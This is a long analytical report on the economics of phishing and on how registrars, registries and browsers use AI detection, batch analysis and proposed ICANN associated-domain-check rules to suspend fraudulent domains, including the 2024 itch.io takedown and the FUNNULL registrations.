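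A single gang in control of all phishing would stop expanding before the peak. But nobody can keep newcomers out, so people keep joining until the average hour of phishing brings in only what it costs, including the wages they could have earned elsewhere.

As a hypothetical example, suppose phishing brings in $100 an hour when hardly anyone does it, and this hourly return falls by $10 for every thousand hours that phishers collectively put in each week.

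| Cost of an hour's phishing | Hours a week when newcomers stop joining | Total takings a week |
|---|---|---|
| $70 | 3,000 | $210,000 |
| $50 | 5,000 | $250,000 |
| $40 | 6,000 | $240,000 |
| $20 | 8,000 | $160,000 |

Herley and Florêncio's most surprising claim is that making phishing easier leads to more of it but lowers total losses. If automation cuts the cost from $40 to $20, phishers work a third more hours and steal a third less. A registrar would see only the increase in phishing, through a rise in the reports it receives.

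The theory's weak point is at the top of the table, where total takings rise as the cost of an hour falls from $70 to $50. Herley and Florêncio considered whether phishing might still be on this early part of the curve. They argued that newcomers would keep arriving until it passed the peak, unless phishing at the peak would cost more than it brought in, and they took that exception to mean that phishing couldn't work at all. But in the first row, phishing at the peak would lose money (5,000 hours at $70 cost $350,000 and bring in $250,000), while 3,000 hours would still cover their cost. The theory alone therefore doesn't show whether AI will reduce or increase total losses.

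Their evidence that phishing had passed the peak was a survey in which 66% of people had received phishing emails. People who have received a phishing email can still lose money to a later message, particularly if it is better written or arrives as a text.

They answered several other objections more convincingly. One was that phishing was too new to have stabilized. They replied that profitable openings rarely last. English privateers who began raiding Spanish and French ships in 1625, for example, lost their unusual profits within four years. Another objection was that no one would continue phishing for such poor pay. They answered that stories of easy money attract new people as fast as disappointed ones leave, and that experienced phishers may earn more by selling tools to beginners. They put American phishing losses at about $61 million a year, or roughly $540 for each of the 113,000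 participants that another study had counted in an underground market.

Published replies are mostly short. Moriarty (2009), in the mailing-list post *Re*, pointed out that less than the American minimum wage is a good living in many countries. This fits the model, which predicts that people with the worst alternatives will take over the trade and push the average return down to what they could earn elsewhere. Schneier (2012), in *Cybercrime as a Tragedy of the Commons*, quoted a later essay saying that a few criminals do well while most struggle. An average of $540 could therefore include a handful of gangs with large profits, and those gangs could run many of the sites.

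Recent figures suggest that many potential victims remain, at least for card theft. Darcula's users collected about 126,000 cards a month. After the network shut down, criminals turned to a successor called Magic Mouse, which Red Hot Cyber linked to at least 650,000 a month. If Darcula had already reached most of the people who fall for scam messages, its successor could hardly have stolen five times as many cards. Some of the increase may come from criminals who previously used other kits.

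Complaints to the American police are harder to interpret. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives these totals:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and spoofing complaints | 298,878 | 193,407 | 191,561 |
| Reported losses | $18.7 million | $70.0 million | $215.8 million |
| Loss per complaint | $63 | $362 | $1,127 |
| Investment fraud complaints | 39,570 | 47,919 | 72,984 |
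| Reported losses | $4.57 billion | $6.57 billion | $8.65 billion |
| Loss per complaint | $115,000 | $137,000 | $119,000 |

Phishing complaints fell by 36% in two years, which would fit a limited supply of victims. But losses rose more than elevenfold, whereas Herley and Florêncio's argument predicts that they would fall if AI made phishing cheaper. Neither trend is strong evidence, because many people complain about phishing messages without having lost money, and a few very large losses can dominate a total. In one identity theft survey that Herley and Florêncio describe, including one person's doubtful $485,000 claim would have raised the national estimate from $15.6 billion to $27.9 billion.

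The figures for investment fraud are clearer. Complaints rose by 84% while the average loss stayed about the same. If fraudsters were running out of people with savings, the average loss should have dropped. Investment fraud is also where AI saves the most labour, so it may grow fastest, and there is the least reason to expect a shortage of victims to limit that growth.

### Twofold and tenfold growth

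Phishing attacks rose by over 180% in the four years to April 2025, by Interisle's count. At that pace they would double in less than three years and increase tenfold in about nine. Interisle's count has since more than doubled in one year, probably in part because its sources changed. APWG's monthly totals have stayed below their April 2023 level, even at their highest point since then, in June 2026. A doubling is therefore a realistic planning case, and a tenfold rise is a stress test.

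The next table uses the 2007 victim figures to estimate total harm as a multiple of today's. "Fixed" capacity means that the registrar's desk can decide only 1,500 reports a day and takes the newest first. The table assumes that nobody else removes the sites the desk never reaches and that they stay online for two weeks, which gives 18 + 13 × 8 = 122 victims per site.

The last two columns assume a limited number of people who could fall for the scam. If today's sites catch half of them, a second set of sites can catch only half of those who remain, so doubling the sites raises the share caught from 50% to 75%.

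| Sites | Capacity | Unlimited victims | Sites already catch 10% of the pool | Sites already catch 50% of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | Grows with reports | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Twofold | Fixed | 4.2 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| Tenfold | Grows with reports | 10 | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| Tenfold | Fixed | 36 | 9.8 | 2.0 |

If the supply of victims is unlimited and capacity keeps growing, harm rises in proportion to the number of sites. This assumes that a new site catches as many people as an old one did, which would be wrong if fraudsters were spreading the same messages over more domains. A large bank or payment company could test this assumption by repeating the web-log study every year and publishing the number of victims per site.

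The jump from 2 to 4.2 with fixed capacity comes almost entirely from the assumption that neglected sites keep catching 8 people a day. If browser warnings blocked 90% of visits after the first day, both before and after the growth, the multiple would be 2.3 for a twofold rise in sites and 14 for a tenfold one. Good blocklist coverage can therefore offset much of the harm from an overloaded abuse desk. Measuring how old reports are when registrars decide them, and how many victims still reach a site on each day after its listing, would replace the guesswork. Registrars already have the report ages in their ticket systems.

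The size of the pool matters most for tenfold growth, where it changes the result from 36 to 2. Banks could estimate it by counting customers who fall for more than one site in the same period. If sites catch people at random and today's sites already reach half the pool, about 31% of victims should be repeat victims. If they reach a tenth of the pool, the share should be only about 5%. Both percentages would be lower if some victims became more careful after the first theft, so a low repeat rate would be weaker evidence of a large pool than a high rate would be of a nearly exhausted one.

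## Automating detection and removal

An abuse desk with a fixed staff falls behind when fraud sites multiply, and software could remove that limit. In *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?* (2025), the slower of two commercial language models took an average of 5.29 seconds to classify a web page. At that speed, it would need about 640 hours to process all 432,796 phishing reports that Namecheap and Spaceship received in 2025. Staff who spent five minutes on each report would need about 36,000 hours.

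The saving in money could be just as large. At an assumed one cent a page, the model would cost about $4,300, compared with $720,000 for staff paid a hypothetical $20 an hour. But software also makes mistakes quickly, and some of them take legitimate businesses offline.

### Screening names at registration

The earliest chance to stop a fraud site is when somebody buys the domain. EURid, the .eu registry, uses an AI system called APEWS to score new registrations and suspend suspicious names before anyone can misuse them (EURid, 2025). Digital Watch's *EURid uses AI-driven system for domain name suspension* explains that APEWS's developers matched .eu names against blocklists and trained the model on the results. The model may therefore be weaker on the kinds of fraud that blocklists miss.

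There is usually no web page to examine at this stage, but fraudsters repeat themselves. Nosyk and colleagues cite a 14-month study of .eu in which 20 campaigns accounted for 80% of malicious registrations. In three of the campaigns, buyers gave street addresses that didn't exist in the countries they named.

APEWS helped EURid identify more than 56,000 suspicious registrations in 2025, and the registry suspended nearly 30,000 of them after verification (EURid, 2026). It gained nearly 750,000 new names that year (DotRoll, 2026), so it flagged about 7.5% of them and suspended 4%. If the other 26,000 flagged names all belonged to honest buyers, about 3.6% of honest buyers came under suspicion.

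These figures don't measure how much of the fraud APEWS catches, because they don't include a count of the fraudulent names it let through. Some of the suspended names may also have belonged to honest people who never completed the verification.

The .nl and .be registries screen new names with machine learning too, but most registrars do very little at this stage. Nosyk and colleagues tried adding facebook-login-page and office365-my-account to their shopping carts at many registrars, and only two refused. Another registrar automatically suggested facebook-login-page.company for "a secure and official login page for Facebook users".

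Lim and colleagues recommend watching new registrations for bulk purchases and high-risk keywords. Screening at a few companies could reach a lot of fraud, since ten registrars sold 59% of the attackers' domains that Mashood and Nabeel could trace to a registrar. But keywords don't catch random-looking names, and none of the registrars that Nosyk and colleagues tested objected to a random string of characters.

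The security company EfficientIP reports spotting phishing domains before they were registered. *Researchers Identify AliExpress Phishing Domains Before Registration* (Mascellino, 2026) describes ten .cyou domains that the company flagged on 9 June and that went live on 2 July. All ten led to a fake AliExpress site that another security service had already tagged in May.

EfficientIP didn't explain its method. Each name had one digit and five letters, a pattern with about 119 million possible combinations if the digit's position is fixed, so guessing ten at random would be very unlikely. But to judge the method, we would need to know how many other names EfficientIP flagged that were never registered or turned out to be harmless.

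### How rare fraud multiplies false alarms

By mid-May 2026, blocklists had listed 10% of the new gTLD domains from 2025, according to Aaron, Strutt and Rose in *Malicious Actors Accounted for as much as 20%*. If a registry screened 100,000 new domains and the same share were malicious, there would be 10,000 malicious domains to find. A detector that caught 95% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would suspend 9,500 malicious domains and 900 innocent ones, so about one suspension in twelve would be a mistake.

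The same detector is much less precise when fraud is rarer, because there are fewer fraud domains to catch and slightly more innocent ones to flag by mistake.

| Share that is malicious | Fraud domains suspended | Innocent domains suspended | Share of suspensions that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19,000 | 800 | 4% |
| 10% | 9,500 | 900 | 9% |
| 1% | 950 | 990 | 51% |
| 0.47% | 447 | 995 | 69% |
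| 0.1% | 95 | 999 | 91% |

The lower rows matter for anyone who scans existing domains instead of new ones. The 0.47% is the rate of abuse that the registry operator Identity Digital found across its domain endings in 2025, according to Shah's presentation for the company, *Evidence Based DNS abuse mitigation*. New websites can have a low rate too. Kaur and colleagues ran their AI investigator on more than 550,000 sites with new security certificates and confirmed 0.7% as scams.

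Laboratory tests often use a much higher share of fraud than this. *Small Language Models for Phishing Website Detection* (2025) tests models on 500 phishing sites and 500 harmless ones. With an even split, only about 1% of our detector's suspensions would be mistakes, so a registry that relied on such a test would expect far fewer mistaken suspensions than it would get.

A second check can remove most of the false alarms. If another detector with the same error rates examined every domain the first one flagged, and their mistakes were unrelated, the 10% example would end with 9,025 fraud domains and nine innocent ones suspended. Real detectors tend to make mistakes on the same odd-looking pages, so the improvement would be smaller. Checking in stages also saves money, because the slower, more expensive model examines only 10,400 domains instead of 100,000.

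### Finding and judging pages

Once a site has a security certificate, software can find it in the public certificate logs and examine the page. The detector in *Phishing the Phishers with SpecularNet* (2026) does this without comparing the page with a library of known brands. It detected up to 97% of the phishing pages that other detectors had found through new certificates. The test didn't include pages that those detectors missed, so the result doesn't measure how much of all phishing it would catch.

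Language models can analyse a page's text, code and appearance together. In one comparison, OpenAI's GPT detected 93.9% of phishing sites and misclassified 2.9% of harmless sites as phishing. Google's Gemini detected 90.5% and misclassified 6.2%, but it was faster, at 2.87 seconds a page.

GPT was also unsure about 22% of the harmless sites. Among the 90,000 innocent domains in our example, that would leave about 20,000 for people to check. At five minutes each, this is nearly a year's work for one employee. GPT would also wrongly flag about 2,600 of the innocent domains. The tests date from 2025, and newer models may well be more decisive and accurate.

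Letting a model investigate a page can improve phishing detection. *MemoPhishAgent* (2026) describes a system that chooses among five tools, such as viewing a screenshot or searching the web, and draws on a memory. The system takes 4.46 seconds per address. A model given the page's text and screenshot in a single prompt raised few false alarms but missed many phishing pages. A version that always used the tools in the same order found more phishing but often relied on weak evidence.

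### Warnings inside the browser

A detector in the browser can examine a page when somebody opens it. *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome* (Bawa, Lim and Lu, 2025) describes one that Google added to Chrome in May 2025. Tech support scammers try to convince people that their computer has a serious fault, to get them to pay for useless repairs or hand over control of it. If a page behaved suspiciously, for example by trying to lock the keyboard, Chrome used Gemini Nano, a small language model on the user's device, to work out what the page was for. Chrome then sent the result to Google's Safe Browsing service, which made the final decision.

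Because the model ran on the user's device, Chrome could check the same page the user saw, even if the site disappeared before Google's crawlers could visit it.

In October 2026 Google moved this check to its servers for people who use Enhanced Protection, an optional Chrome setting. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Chrome flags malicious commands that scammers pass off as fixes* that the check now also covers fake antivirus and browser-update scams. Chrome sends the page's text to Google only if the site shows strong signs of a scam, and Google says it doesn't keep the text. Because the text comes from a user's browser, the check should still work on sites that hide from crawlers.

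Google says Enhanced Protection makes people ten times safer from scams than the standard setting. Pogorelec explains that this figure compares the average number of warnings users see under each setting. Ten times as many warnings about harmless pages would produce the same figure. Measuring safety would require counting how many people lost money or passwords under each setting, and accounting for how people who choose extra protection may browse differently.

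Chrome will soon give more warnings, too. It now shows a milder one when a page resembles known scams but Google isn't sure, and keeps the full red screen for sites Google knows are dangerous. The milder warning suits uncertain evidence better than a takedown, because visitors can still continue to the site. But Rijo (2026), in *Chrome adds suspicious-site warnings for 1 billion Enhanced Protection users*, points out that Google's announcement doesn't tell site owners how they would learn of a warning or get a mistake reviewed. A small shop could lose customers without knowing why.

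Microsoft offers some evidence that faster reporting can reduce how many people see a scam. Its Edge browser uses an on-device computer vision model to spot full-screen scams, such as fake virus alerts. Microsoft's *Protecting more Edge users with expanded Scareware blocker availability and real-time protection* (2025) describes a scam in which criminals posed as police and demanded payment. By the time the first user reported it, 30% of its targets had already seen it. When the scam reappeared on a new site, a faster reporting process let SmartScreen start blocking it after only 5% had seen it.

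Microsoft picked this one scam as an example, so the improvement may not be typical. Microsoft has since added a sensor that lets Edge alert SmartScreen to a scam without waiting for a user to report it, although the sensor was off by default at launch.

### Reports written by machines

Software can also collect the evidence, work out which company to contact and follow up if nobody replies. Netcraft's *Your Phishing Takedown Program Looks Active. But Is It Protecting Anyone?* gives the company's median phishing takedown time as 33 minutes and the industry average as about 24 hours. Netcraft sells this service, and comparing its median with an average probably overstates its advantage.

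Netcraft also says that attacks on its customers fell by 44% over five years while rising elsewhere, and suggests that fraudsters moved to easier targets. The drop is good for those customers, but if fraudsters just attacked other companies instead, the total number of victims may not have fallen.

Automated reports can save the recipient work if they are accurate. A cloud provider found that 95–96% of Netcraft's reports contained enough information to act on, about 30 percentage points more than other providers' reports. At those rates, the recipient would have to discard 40 to 50 of every 1,000 reports from Netcraft and roughly 350 of every 1,000 from the others. If AI makes reports almost effortless to write, careless senders can produce far more of them, and recipients will still have to check them.

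As an example of that burden, the registry Identity Digital reviewed 85,852 reported domains in the last quarter of 2025. It received 66,487 phishing reports about 21,207 domains, or about three per domain, and itself suspended 3,474 of those domains. It received about as many reports in the category "other", which covered 63,842 domains, and suspended only 566 of them.

These low rates don't prove the remaining reports were wrong. According to Shah, Identity Digital first sends a well-supported report to the registrar and suspends the domain only if the registrar doesn't act in time. Shah also doesn't say how many of the reports came from software.

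A registrar could use software to track how often each sender's reports are accurate, and handle reports from reliable senders first. New senders would still need a fair chance, since an ordinary person who reports one fake courier page has no track record.

### How itch.io lost its domain

In December 2024, a complaint from the brand-protection company BrandShield led to the games marketplace Itch.io losing its entire domain. BrandShield uses AI to search the web for misuse of its clients' brands, and the toy company Funko was one of those clients. Itch.io hosts games and pages by independent developers. Its founder, Leaf Corcoran, thought the trouble started when a user made a fan page for the video game Funko Fusion, according to GamesHub's *Itch.io back online after alleged Funko-inspired takedown*.

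BrandShield sent "fraud and phishing" reports about the page to itch.io's registrar, iwantmyname, and its hosting provider instead of sending itch.io a copyright notice, Gizmodo reported. Itch.io removed the page as soon as it received notice of the reports and told the registrar, but the registrar disabled the domain anyway. According to PC Gamer, itch.io suspected that an automated system had disabled the domain because nobody had read its reply.

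The marketplace was down for several hours, although Techdirt's *IP Slapstick* notes that its numerical address still worked.

Funko and BrandShield both issued statements blaming the registrar, as Video Games Chronicle reported in *Funko and BrandShield say it wasn’t their fault itch.io was taken offline*. Funko said BrandShield had asked for only the page to be removed, not the whole domain. BrandShield told Gizmodo that its AI had correctly identified infringing content. Corcoran blamed BrandShield. Itch.io's side argued, in comments reprinted by Slashdot, that a copyright request about one page doesn't bring down a whole domain, and that a false claim of malicious activity had caused the outage.

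BrandShield may have asked only for the page's removal, but it reported the page as phishing to the registrar, which can't remove a single page. The registrar still should have noticed that the domain served a large marketplace and that the page was already gone.

BrandShield's AI may have been right about the trademark, in which case an accuracy test would have counted this case as a success. The damage occurred because a brand dispute was treated as phishing and nobody read the reply, so a more accurate detector might not have prevented it.

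### Appeals and quick reinstatement

Some wrongful suspensions are unavoidable, so it matters how quickly owners can get their domains back. If the 900 innocent owners in our example each wait three days, they lose 64,800 hours in total, compared with at most 1,800 if a reviewer restores each domain within two hours.

Identity Digital's process lets the registrar appeal a suspension by supplying more information, and the registry lifts the suspension if the information is good enough. The owner therefore depends on the registrar to take up the case. This process wouldn't have helped itch.io much, since its registrar had apparently ignored its message. Owners would be safer if they could directly contact a person who can restore the domain, particularly at companies that suspend domains automatically.

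Fraudsters would appeal too, and could use AI to write convincing appeals. A registrar could temporarily restore a long-established business's domain while it investigates, but keep a two-day-old domain with a fake bank login offline. It could use the same distinction to decide which suspensions to automate. Delaying a new name for a day does little harm to an honest buyer, but a person should check before a registrar suspends a working marketplace, because even an hour offline can cut off thousands of people.

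### Whether the accuracy lasts

Fraudsters change their methods once detectors start to catch them, so a test on old examples can overstate how well a detector works. *DRIFT* (2026) examines three detectors of malware-generated domain names. The researchers trained each on one year's names and tested it on names from later years, up to 2025. The share of malicious names they missed rose sharply as the gap between training and test years widened, and retraining them every year helped only briefly.

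Detectors that examine the page itself seem to stay accurate longer. SpecularNet's performance fell by about 10% on 6,000 websites from early 2026, although its training data was nearly five years old. *PP3D* (2025) reports that its detector, which looks for scams in images of web pages, caught 97.8% of scams from a later collection with 1% false alarms. These detectors may last longer because a fraudster can replace a random domain name at almost no cost, but a fake bank page still has to look like the bank and ask for a password. The studies can't confirm this explanation because they tested different kinds of abuse.

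PP3D's false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because the test included only 500 harmless images and 1% of those is five mistakes. With so few mistakes, the true rate could easily be half or twice as high, so the number of innocent domains in our example could be anywhere from 450 to 1,800 instead of 900.

False alarms can also increase when fraudsters don't change their methods. *CyberCane* (2026) tests email phishing detectors that their developers had set to flag at most 1% of legitimate messages. On different kinds of legitimate mail, the detectors exceeded that limit by 9 to 94 times. Rewriting the phishing emails with a language model didn't help them get past the trained detectors.

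A domain detector with the smallest of those overruns would suspend about 8,100 innocent domains in our example, almost as many as the 9,500 fraudulent ones. Scoring emails only by their similarity to known phishing reduced the problem by a factor of 2.7 to 6.1 but didn't eliminate it. A registrar can check for the same problem by running a new detector on its own customers' domains for a few weeks without letting it suspend any, and having staff review a sample of what it flags.

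## Suspending batches and checking buyers

The fraudster behind parcel-redelivery.example probably bought several dozen domain names at once. If the registrar suspends them all after the first report, most will never reach anyone's phone, whereas suspending them one at a time means waiting for a new report, and often new victims, for each. Suspending whole batches could also keep the abuse desk's work manageable, because a fraudster who buys ten times as many names in the same number of batches creates no more batches to investigate.

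### From one domain to the rest

Registrars call a review of a customer's other domains an associated domain check. Suppose a fraudster bought 40 domains in one evening and has used two so far. The registrar has confirmed that one of the two hosts a fake courier page and that the customer bought it for that purpose. If someone had hacked the site instead, the owner's other domains would probably be legitimate.

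Registrar staff first list the other domains in the customer's account, then look for accounts with the same payment card, phone number or internet address. If the fraudster split the purchase among four accounts, a shared card can reveal the connection. Staff can also search for domains that were bought at about the same time, use the same nameservers (the machines that answer lookups for a domain), or follow the same naming pattern, such as parcel-redelivery-2.example.

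Some of these clues are weak on their own. Namecheap sold 10.2 million new gTLD domains in 2025, or about one every three seconds, so a name sold five seconds after the fraudster's could easily belong to a different buyer. Many customers also use their registrar's standard nameservers. Two names with the same odd spelling and the same unusual nameservers, bought in the same minute, are much better evidence of a single buyer.

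Staff then decide what to do about each name. A second fake courier page is an easy case. The 38 unused names are harder because they have no page to examine, so staff judge them by how strongly they are linked to the first two.

Outsiders can see the domain name, its registrar, the time of registration and the nameservers. They used to see many owners' names and addresses too, but privacy rules now hide most of them. Interisle points out that registrars also have contact details, payment records and customers' IP addresses, so they can find connections that a blocklist operator can't.

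Suspending the unused names also makes each site more expensive. The 40 names cost $80 at $2 each, so a fraudster who gets to use only two has paid $40 for each. Fraudsters can respond by buying fewer names at a time from more accounts, but that takes more effort.

### FUNNULL's domains

FUNNULL, a content delivery network that serves criminals in Southeast Asia, operated on a far larger scale. Interisle estimates that it registered or supported perhaps more than a million domains, with software generating the names. Most of the cryptocurrency investment scam sites reported to the FBI were linked to FUNNULL. American victims reported losses of over $200 million, averaging more than $150,000 each, which implies roughly 1,300 victims.

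On 29 May 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned FUNNULL and its administrator, which froze their American assets and barred Americans from doing business with them. The FBI also released a list of more than 332,000 domains it had found on FUNNULL's infrastructure. Only 56.6% of them ever appeared on the blocklists that Interisle monitors, so those lists missed about 144,000. Some of the missed domains may not have been fraud sites, since FUNNULL also hosted thousands of illegal gambling sites.

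FUNNULL kept buying domains after the sanctions. Interisle found thousands of new registrations under .LOAN alone, including large sets at American registrars. The sanctions prohibit such sales, but a registrar has to recognise the customer first, and FUNNULL was unlikely to give its real name. A registrar could have used the FBI's list of domains to find the accounts that bought them and check what else those accounts owned. Outsiders can't tell whether any registrar did this.

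The .LOAN ending grew from about 7,000 names in January 2024 to 132,258 by September 2025. About three quarters of these were all digits, and many came from the sequence 00001.loan to 99999.loan. FUNNULL left gaps in the sequence and spread similar numeric names across other endings and registrars.

Blocklists caught some of these names but missed others with nearby numbers. Interisle gives 14 examples between 22238.pink and 22322.pink. A blocklist, the security company Infoblox or the FBI had flagged seven of them, and nobody had flagged the other seven.

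To find the missing names, Interisle started from blocklisted ones and looked for others with the same registrar, hosting and naming pattern, usually bought less than ten minutes apart. Its staff then checked the records by hand.

| Ending | Blocklisted | Found by association | Increase | Blocklisted names removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .LOAN | 76,892 | 31,777 | 41% | 7.2% |
| .PINK | 22,987 | 8,798 | 38% | 16.3% |
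| .GIFT | 528 | 332 | 63% | 9% |

(The last column covers removals within a year of registration for .LOAN and by September 2025 for the others. The .PINK percentage uses the 19,419 names that blocklists had added by then.)

Interisle also reports that registrars and registries had suspended none of the names it found by association, but this finding covers only about five weeks. Interisle took these unlisted names from zone files dated 30 July and 2 September 2025, so a name suspended in March would have been missing from both files, and Interisle would not have found it. The low removal rates for blocklisted names are better evidence of inaction, because a blocklist can still show a name after its suspension.

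Some batches would have been easy for a registrar to find. Someone bought 442 .PINK domains from the registrar Chengdu West, each made of "teleg" and four random letters, and used them to phish Telegram users. Blocklists caught fewer than 80 of them. A search of the registrar's own sales could have found the rest, but several months later only 34 of the 442 had been suspended.

Interisle chose .GIFT at random from small endings with no history of abuse, and still linked about 15% of its names to abusive buyers.

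The .BOND domain shows how hard it can be to decide which names to suspend. One buyer registered at least 350,000 .BOND names through Key-Systems between January and October 2025, with names like cremation-services-37263.bond. According to Interisle, the names were evidently registered for an advertising network that other people abused to spread malware. If so, the buyer may not have taken part in the attacks, and suspending every name would have shut down the whole network to stop some of its users.

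The largest single batch Interisle reported was also in .BOND. GMO registered the batch's 10,848 names on 25 November 2025, between 18:02:02 and 23:20:38. Interisle gives the rate as 106 a minute, but those times work out to about 34. GMO had more than five hours to notice the purchases and pause them.

### How common batches are

ICANN's research office looked for batches across all gTLDs. In *Detecting Malicious Domain Registration Batches*, Cheadle, Gañán and colleagues examined 16.6 million domains registered in the first three months of 2025. They grouped the domains by registrar and nameservers, then used a clustering program to join names registered within five seconds of each other. A batch could last much longer than five seconds, as long as each registration came within five seconds of the previous one.

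They then kept only batches of 10 to 1,000 names that looked alike. The names in some batches shared three-character sequences, while those in others had similar unusual features, such as a high proportion of digits. The registrar Realtime Register compared a sample of the results with its account records. Every batch of 10 or more names in the sample belonged to a single account, but smaller batches sometimes contained names from more than one customer.

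| Type of domain | In a batch of any size | In a batch that passed the filters |
|---|---|---|
| All new gTLD domains | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Blocklisted for spam | 65.1% | 45.7% |
| Blocklisted for phishing | 46.7% | 24.2% |

Bulk buying is a much better sign of spam than of phishing. A rule limited to the filtered batches would cover about one in six new domains but less than a quarter of the phishing domains. Blocklists had flagged only about 2% of the names in those batches for phishing, so a registrar needs to start from a confirmed bad domain. Suspending every batch would affect many buyers with no known connection to phishing.

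Interisle's estimate of bulk buying is far higher, at 88% of blocklisted domains. It allowed ten minutes between purchases in the same batch, which makes it easier to group unrelated purchases together. Dynadot, for example, sold an average of one domain every 31 seconds that was later blocklisted. Purchases by many separate criminals could therefore look like one huge batch, unless differences in nameservers or spelling separated them. Cheadle and colleagues probably underestimate bulk buying, because their filters leave out large batches and slow, deliberate buying.

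Cheadle and colleagues report that counting the rest of a batch as suspect, along with its blocklisted domains, increases the number of suspected domains by 80%. But they also describe the increase as two more domains for every three on blocklists, which is 67%. They don't give the total they divided by, so it is unclear which figure is right. Interisle repeats both and uses 67% in its projection of 16.8 million criminal purchases. Using 80% would raise the projection to 18.2 million.

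A bigger problem with that estimate is that Interisle applied the ratio to every type of blocklisted domain, although Cheadle and colleagues left spam out when they calculated it. The FBI's list gives a rough check that doesn't depend on finding batches. For every 100 FUNNULL domains on blocklists, about 77 others were missing from them. That is close to 80%, but FUNNULL was not a typical buyer.

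The additional domains may not all be fraudulent. Cheadle and colleagues checked some of the batches by hand and found none that mixed unrelated domains, but one customer can own both legitimate and fraudulent domains. Nosyk and colleagues cite a 2010 study in which 73% of domains found by association later appeared on blocklists. The other 27% may have been legitimate, or fraudulent but never blocklisted.

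A registrar could also act sooner by checking associated domains. Cheadle and colleagues list ten domains from a malware batch registered on 2 January 2025. A blocklist flagged one that day and seven more over the next six days, but never flagged the other two. Across the study, about 23,000 of 102,000 malicious domains in batches could have been detected earlier this way if registration data had been available immediately.

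ICANN's copy of the data arrives one to seven days late. A newer ICANN study accounted for such delays. CircleID's *ICANN Study Links 56% of Malicious Domains to Related Registrations* reports that the study found at least one associated domain for 56.4% of malicious domains, but only 4.6% could have been detected earlier. Registrars could do better because they know about each sale as it happens.

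### What ICANN may require

Some companies already run these checks. A registry that supported making them compulsory called them a "simple and effective measure" in ICANN's *Public Comment*. But the practice isn't widely known. Paul McGrady, who chairs the group writing ICANN's proposed rules, said in GNSO's *DNS Abuse Mitigation PDP1 Working Group* (2026) that he had filed many abuse complaints over the years but learned of the checks only a few months earlier.

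The current contract requires a registrar to act on a reported domain, but not to look for others. In December 2025 the Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO), which develops ICANN's policy for gTLDs, voted to start work on a rule that would change this. Its *DNSAM PDP 1 Initial Report* (2026), published on 18 August, contains eight preliminary recommendations.

Under the proposal, a registrar with good evidence that a customer is using a domain for abuse would have to investigate associated domains "promptly". It would use information it can already reasonably access, such as account details, nameservers and naming patterns. Hacked domains wouldn't trigger a check. The registrar would need a written procedure and records to show ICANN. ICANN would review the policy after two years.

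The proposal doesn't require registrars to check with one another, although FUNNULL used several. This gap may matter less than it seems, since Dynadot alone sold 84,449 of the roughly 108,700 .LOAN names that Interisle linked to abuse. Checks at that one registrar could have reached more than three quarters of them.

The definition of abuse may be a bigger obstacle. It excludes investment scams, so a fake trading site wouldn't trigger a check unless the registrar also found phishing, malware or another listed abuse. The proposal is also unclear about unused names. Registrars would have to check whether associated domains "are used" for abuse, but the proposal's explanation also mentions domains "registered for the purpose" of abuse. A check could prevent the most harm when names are still unused, so the final version should specify when a registrar must suspend such names.

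Registrars helped choose the topic. EuroDNS's *ICANN 85 Mumbai*, by a co-chair of the registrars' abuse group, explains that companies had just finished negotiating the 2024 contract changes and were reluctant to negotiate again. Registrars worked with registries to identify gaps that a policy process could fill.

They have also worried about the workload. If each case took five minutes, as Ching assumed, the reports that Namecheap and Spaceship confirmed in 2025 would take about 9,700 hours, or a year's work for five to six full-time employees. But each check could prevent later reports about the same customer. In the same exchange, Trachtenberg, who represents intellectual property owners in the working group, estimated that registrars receive about a million valid phishing reports a year and doubted that these involved a million separate criminals. If he is right, one check could often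 settle several reports.

Security firms and businesses generally want stronger rules. On behalf of the security company CleanDNS, Lewis-Evans (2025), in *Public Comment*, supported associated domain checks and limits on automated buying. Alvarez and Hughes, in *Moving Beyond Associated Domain Checks*, welcomed the checks but also called for a ban on short-term domain leasing. The ICANN Business Constituency (2026), in *Input on DNS Abuse Mitigation PDP 1 (Associated Domain Checks)*, asked for mandatory action within a set time. Most of the working group preferred to keep the word "promptly" from the current contract.

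Civil society groups worry more about what registrars might do with the information. GNSO's *NCSG Interim HRIA DNS Abuse PDP* (2026), a session on the policy's effects on human rights, raised concerns about the privacy of payment records and account behaviour, and about the use of suspension to silence speech. The proposal addresses some of these concerns by telling registrars to use only the personal data they need and not to assume that domains with a shared attribute have the same owner. A reseller, for instance, may buy domains for hundreds of unrelated customers.

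Public comments in September broadly supported the checks. According to CircleID's *ICANN Commenters Urge Limits on Proposed Domain Abuse Checks*, Fatima Cambronero argued that a connection to a fraudster should be enough to investigate a domain but not to suspend it. Internet providers asked ICANN to count false positives, appeals and reinstatements when it reviews the policy. Those figures would be more useful than a count of suspended domains, which would also rise if registrars suspended legitimate ones.

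ICANN doesn't require registrars or registries to offer an appeal when they suspend a domain for abuse, and registrars and registries see no need for such a requirement, according to Domain Brief's *CENTR wirbt bei ICANN für eine risikobasierte Prüfung der Domaininhaber*. Appeals may get a separate policy process, but the GNSO's council hadn't approved one by early November. Leaving appeals until later is risky because one mistaken link could take down dozens of an honest customer's domains at once.

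The checks are still a proposal as of December 2026. The working group must finish its final report, and the GNSO's council and ICANN's board must then approve it. Governments want the rules in place before new gTLDs go live and have suggested that registrars also share information with one another, according to Domain Brief's *Die Regierungen wollen strengere Regeln gegen Missbrauch, bevor neue Endungen online gehen*.

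A second policy process would cover automated buying through unrestricted API access. The GNSO's council approved it in the same December vote but didn't set a start date. CircleID's *ICANN87 in Bali Puts DNS Abuse and New gTLD Implementation in Focus* lists an October session on a second process and human rights. Registrars can restrict API access without waiting for that process. GoDaddy already limits its domain-availability API to customers with at least 50 domains, though Nosyk and colleagues had no data on whether this reduced abuse.

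### Checking the buyer

A registrar could also check customers before activating their domains. ICANN's contracts generally give registrars 15 days to check the format of a new domain's registration data and get the owner to confirm an email address or phone number. Scammers can finish using many fake courier sites before then, since half of the fake US Postal Service domains that Lim and colleagues studied were on a blocklist within 1.4 days.

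Governments on ICANN's advisory committee want registrars to check buyers before their domains go live. Registrars are willing to discuss the deadline for these checks but have asked for more evidence from country-code domains.

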